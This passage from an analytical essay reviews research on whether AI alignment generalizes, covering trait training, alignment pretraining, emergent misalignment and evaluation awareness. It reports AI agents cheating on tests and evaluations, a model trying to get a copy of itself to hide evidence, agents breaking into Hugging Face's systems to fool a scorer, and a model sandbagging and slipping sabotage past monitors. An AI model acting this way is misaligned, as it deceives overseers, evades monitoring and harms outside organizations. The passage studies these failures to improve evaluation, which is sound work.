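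Some of the improvement comes from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. In cases where neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a 0-to-1 scale. However, seven of those 20 tested the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and scores barely changed on the tests of scheming and of deception in a model's reasoning.

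Models might also behave better because they recognize a test. The trained model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real user conversations, where this is less likely, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. Misconduct also remained very common in some tests. In one test of deception while using tools, training reduced it from 91.3% to 67.8%. These results support the claim that good behaviour spreads, but don't yet show that it spreads reliably.

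### How firmly the traits hold

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to push the models back toward bad behaviour by starting health conversations with a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to give careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not simply become harder to steer.

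They also fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. The table shows how far scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
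| Following OpenAI's published rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model learned to give bad medical advice too, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. This is the result one would hope for, but the comparison has a serious weakness because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same protective effect. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result preliminary.

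### Is alignment one trait?

If good behaviour came from a single underlying trait, a model that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models using 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

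The average was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relation is probably not due to chance, but it is weak. The first principal component, the weighted combination of evaluations that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

More capable models might do better on many alignment tests just because they know more. Removing the part of each score that general capability could explain lowered the average correlation to 0.063, but the first component still accounted for 28.8% of the variance.

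They take this as evidence that different kinds of good behaviour share some common source. That seems reasonable, but a developer can still infer very little about a model's rank on one evaluation from its rank on another. Even EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both test for reward hacking, did not correlate strongly. The analysis also covers only one company's models.

The weak correlations are compatible with the training results. Each of the 13 models had its own training history, and a developer may have fixed flattery in one and cheating in another. Training on many traits at once can still improve many scores. But the correlations are a reason not to treat alignment as one quantity that becomes robust all at once.

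### Documents about AI

If Marks and colleagues are right, developers may also be able to shape the assistant before post-training by changing the text about AI in the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

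The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had based the invented documents on some of these dilemmas but not on the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
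| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on dilemmas that none of the documents described. Removing discussion of AI helped less, perhaps because that model was never trained on text about an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it. The bad examples had little effect. Random guessing would select the misaligned option half the time, so the models that chose it 45% and 51% of the time may have had little tendency either way.

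All four models then received the same post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Another unexpected result was that adding good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2%, without the prompt).

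Tice and colleagues later trained the models on narrow bad behaviour, and the good examples did not protect them from emergent misalignment. A model that starts with a good character can apparently still lose it when new training data are evidence for a different one.

OpenAI's follow-up found that the effect of such documents faded. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

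On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The gap was smaller still on the questions without related documents. On most of the conversational tests, the kind of document a model was trained on made no clear difference, and both kinds left it at least as aligned as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the documents about misaligned AI worked better.

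The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily in later training. If so, it mattered more that the stories were about alignment than what moral they taught.

### Why rewards carried further than documents

The trait training and the document training differ in many ways, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One difference is how closely the tests resembled the training. Tice and colleagues' models read stories about AI dilemmas, then answered short questions about AI dilemmas. OpenAI's tests moved from those questions to ordinary conversations and then to agents, and the effect disappeared along the way. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their models on realistic conversations, and most of their tests required the model to act or give advice, so training and testing had more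 in common.

The stage of training probably matters too. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI did a lot of it after training on the documents. The trait conversations were part of the reinforcement learning itself, so no later stage of ordinary training could have undone their effects. A fair comparison would need to show that the traits survive another round of training for maths and code.

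Documents also work differently from rewards, because a document describes what some AI did, while a reward reinforces what the model itself does. In terms of Bayes' rule, documents change $P(c)$, the prior plausibility of each character, and rewarded answers are evidence about which character the assistant is.

That makes OpenAI's result slightly puzzling. A good and a bad character might solve a maths problem exactly the same way, so training on maths should leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Perhaps 340 million tokens were too few to change the starting probabilities much. The model may also not have generalised from stories about fictional AI systems to its own behaviour. Or heavy reinforcement learning may build habits that don't come from any character, which would limit the persona account.

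The content of the documents may be another reason. Baines and colleagues say the evidence on whether midtraining survives later training is mixed. They cite work in which documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for a model, improved behaviour on agent tests, and some of the effect lasted through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped more than demonstrations alone. Training on explanations might generalise further than training on stories because an explanation includes what the good examples have in common.

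### Broad change in the wrong direction

A value can generalize widely even if it isn't the one developers intended. Evans reports that his team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as favourite music. Each fact was true of many people, but only Adolf Hitler fitted all of them. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics. It had generalized skilfully from a dataset that could easily have passed a safety check.

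The spread can also stop at a boundary that few people would think to test. In another experiment, his team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a few poisonous seafood recipes. The model behaved well on most subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

Evans found similar hidden triggers after other attempts to repair misaligned models, including further training on good data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three such remedies, which reduced misbehaviour, but triggers, including harmless prompts, could still bring some of it out. After such a remedy, a bookkeeping assistant that had learned flattery from ratings of restaurant accounts might show none on every general test and still flatter restaurant owners.

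Evans expects training on narrow good behaviour to affect a model's behaviour broadly, much as training on narrow bad behaviour does. But he points out that almost any kind of misalignment is harmful, while companies want a very particular kind of good behaviour, such as being ethical while also doing what the user asks. They also need the model to behave this way nearly all the time. If a billion people use a model and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a seriously misaligned reply, about a million people will get one.

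Making a character more durable doesn't solve this problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may fix some characters more deeply in a model than brief fine-tuning does, and they warn that it could do the same for unwanted ones. If the bookkeeping company mistook an ingratiating adviser for an honest one and trained it until it resisted change, adding the missing business plans later might no longer correct it.

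## Do more capable models have more reliable goals?

If learned goals became more robust with scale, as perception has, then the more capable of two language models should usually behave better as well as know more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for the models of their day. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and reduced each model's results to one number:

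$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

Row $i$ of $B$ holds model $i$'s standardized results, and $PC_1$ is the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. The paper calculated the rank correlation between models' scores on this component and their results on a range of safety tests, scoring every test so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
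|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes what people consider wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |

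More capable models were better at recognizing wrongdoing but also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A likely reason for the second result is that a model has to work out which answer the user prefers before it can give that answer, and weak models are bad at this.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each case. They list the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment among "dubious intuitive arguments", partly because scores on the usual alignment tests, such as MT-Bench, correlate so closely with capability. This objection seems only half right. The correlation shows that MT-Bench is a poor measure of alignment, but a test that gives the same marks for helping people and for pleasing them couldn't reveal a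 difference between the two.

More accurate image classifiers also handled unfamiliar photographs better without being better at resisting attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult natural photographs, correlated at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy. Resistance to tiny changes that an attacker calculates to fool the network correlated at −0.42 with ordinary accuracy. A reward model's situation in use is closer to the attacked classifier's, because training keeps searching for answers that the reward model overrates.

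These correlations need not hold for other models. The chat models came from different companies with different post-training, and all are far weaker than current ones. A company can also change the result for its own models by training against flattery. OpenAI's 2026 comparison of 13 of its own models found only weak correlations between alignment tests, which also gives little support to the idea that alignment is a single quantity that rises with capability.

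### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that behaves badly may be pursuing the wrong outcome, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

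Suppose the man submits his plan in ten separate conversations. An answer counts as 0 if it points out the double-counted revenue and 1 if it endorses the plan, so the target is always 0.

| Endorsements in ten conversations | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

An assistant that tries to please the man would endorse the plan every time, while one that was merely confused would endorse it only in some conversations. A wrong goal should therefore show up as bias. But bias doesn't prove that the goal is wrong, because an assistant that always misread the same column would also make the same mistake every time.

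Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since the pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Those longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

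The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

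This is reassuring about one danger, but it has two important limits. The tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that training had rewarded the right thing. They divide bias into two further parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

Here $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce the variance and $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$, but not $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$. They worry that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ would come to dominate when rewards are flawed. For example, if the accountants reward flattery, a more capable model will flatter more consistently.

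The measure's other limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that it compares separate attempts, so it can't distinguish an occasional accident from an occasional, well-executed pursuit of the wrong outcome. With two possible outcomes and squared error, the share of error from variance on a single question is one minus the error rate, so it rises as errors become rarer. If an assistant flatters in one conversation out of ten, its variance share is 90%, even if that one endorsement is three carefully argued pages.

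### A capability score that depends on cheating

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI agents, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This capability test also raised a question about the model's goals, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it obtained hidden tests or hidden source code that gave away the answer.

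METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. On these tasks, Sol was evidently much better at getting a passing score than at doing the work the score was supposed to measure.

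Unclear instructions may explain some of the cheating, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But they can't explain all of it, because METR's definition of cheating includes strategies the task had ruled out. Flaws in the test environments gave Sol opportunities to cheat but don't explain why it took them. The remaining explanations are a misgeneralized goal or a training reward that favoured cheating. Testing a finished model from outside can't distinguish between these, so someone would have to see how the original training graders scored similar behaviour.

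METR found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

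### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were Sol.

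Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without using the specified flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings at the start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that all this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

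The agents' mistake helps identify their goal. Satisfying the scorer explains their extra days of work much better than getting the string, which they already had, or completing the task as intended, which wouldn't have required a way to fool the scorer. It explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, although some of those agents had been told they no longer had any chance of passing.

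Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Their goal of respecting the boundary failed even though their capability to recognize it remained intact.

The incident also shows why consistency is hard to judge. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part, so across all the runs the misconduct would count largely as variance. But of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents were recruiting one another, so their runs weren't independent. There was plenty of confusion, and some agents obstructed others' work, but hundreds of agents divided up labour for days, which looks very different from an industrial accident.

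### What caused it?

The prompts told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it, so unclear instructions were not the main cause. But once they reached the message board, they also received assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. The prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but because OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, the result doesn't show how much the prompt's wording contributed. The lower rate is good for customers, but a model that respects a boundary only in one setup hasn't learned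 to respect boundaries in general.

The test itself was partly to blame. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Impossible tasks seem to have led agents to look for ways to cheat, but they don't explain why agents broke into another company's servers when they could have reported that a task was impossible.

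Faulty training rewards explain more of this. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that they had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. Another couldn't set the time on a post with the tools it had, so it gave itself more control over its machine, and training rewarded that too. This kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the internal model.

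However, neither of those agents attacked another company, and attacking Hugging Face gained the agents nothing they couldn't have gotten without it. If the training graders resembled ExploitGym's scorer, the attack fits Langosco and colleagues' description of goal misgeneralization. In the most plausible account, which combines the two explanations, flawed rewards taught the model to get past obstacles by any available means, and the model then did so in a situation where this no longer had any benefit.

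The agents' cooperation may have had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that the habit spread to agents with separate tasks and no such tool, which would be misgeneralization. But in rare cases agents had already improvised their own channels for working together during training, and OpenAI says that training reinforced this too.

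OpenAI is the only source for the training history. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded how the behaviour arose. They also relied heavily on Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. In an earlier post, METR had called for investigations to cover root causes too. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address that. The most direct check would be to repeat the training without the rewarded cheats and see whether the model still behaves this way.

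Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's cases, which affected three organizations, happened in misconfigured tests. An agent in such a test might attack a real company because of a false belief that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, rather than because of a wrong goal. To tell which was the cause, investigators would need to know whether the agent continued after it had evidence that the target was real.

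### A better model and a shelved one

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is more capable than Sol and did better on OpenAI's tests of alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within security limits and its permissions more reliably than Sol. When the company simulated over 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In realistic office and browsing tasks, it was much less likely to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or bypass controls.

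So greater capability can go together with better conduct. But OpenAI had also changed the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, and it strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident. The comparison suggests that this work helped. It can't show how the model would have behaved if OpenAI had only made it more capable.

Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got acts of sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI still judges Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes while reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning being less revealing.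 METR had described this problem in June.

At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, because in internal tests the new model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. GPT-6 Astra had improved at staying in scope, so progress in one model evidently doesn't guarantee a good enough result in the next. The successor was not necessarily worse, since OpenAI may have held it to a stricter standard. The test result could have come from a misgeneralized goal, a reward that favoured overstepping, faulty tests or unclear limits.

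### When a model recognizes the test

Good scores are also hard to interpret because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In a 2025 study of this by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, the rate at which the model recognized tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognizes. If it misbehaves at rate $m_0$ when it doesn't recognize the test and $m_1$ when it does, the measured rate is

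$$m = (1 - r)\,m_0 + r\,m_1.$$

Suppose the rate is 10% when the model thinks the situation is real ($m_0$) and 1% when it recognizes a test ($m_1$); both numbers are invented. If the model recognizes 2% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If it recognizes 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 8.1%, although the model behaves exactly as before when it thinks the situation is real. The effect is modest at these levels, and the model would have to recognize more than half of the tests before recognition alone could cut the measured rate from 10% to 5%. But researchers usually detect recognition from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they may miss cases in which it recognizes a test without mentioning it.

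Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. The ExploitGym agents recognised that they were in an evaluation, and reasoning about the scorer made their behaviour much worse. A model may treat limits as part of a puzzle in an obvious test but respect the same limits in a customer's system. Unless we know how recognising a test affects a particular model, we can't tell whether its test score overstates or understates how well it behaves in real use.

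A fair test would therefore need realistic situations, preferably based on real use, and some way to vary how much they look like a test. If conduct changes when only the appearance changes, the score mostly reflects the appearance. The tester would also need to:

- include tasks with and without an honest solution, and allow the model to say that it can't find one;
- run each task with and without an explicit reminder of the limits;
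- check separately that the model understands those limits;
- repeat each task many times, and examine what happens within the bad runs as well as how often they occur;
- judge conduct by records that the model can't alter, and not only by its own account of its reasoning.

For the bookkeeping assistant, this would mean sending it ordinary-looking plans through the same channel that customers use. Some plans would contain the double-counted revenue and others would be sound, because if every plan were flawed, an assistant that criticized everything would look honest. A few would leave out the records needed to check the revenue, and the correct response would be to say that those records are missing.

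To find out whether capability itself makes goals more reliable, the company would have to build several assistants of different sizes and give them the same post-training. If it also gave the largest one better ratings, as companies do with their newest models, it couldn't tell whether the size or the ratings had made the difference. It would also need to compare the assistants on plans whose flaws they could all find. Otherwise a small assistant that missed the double-counted revenue would look like a large one that had noticed it and kept quiet.
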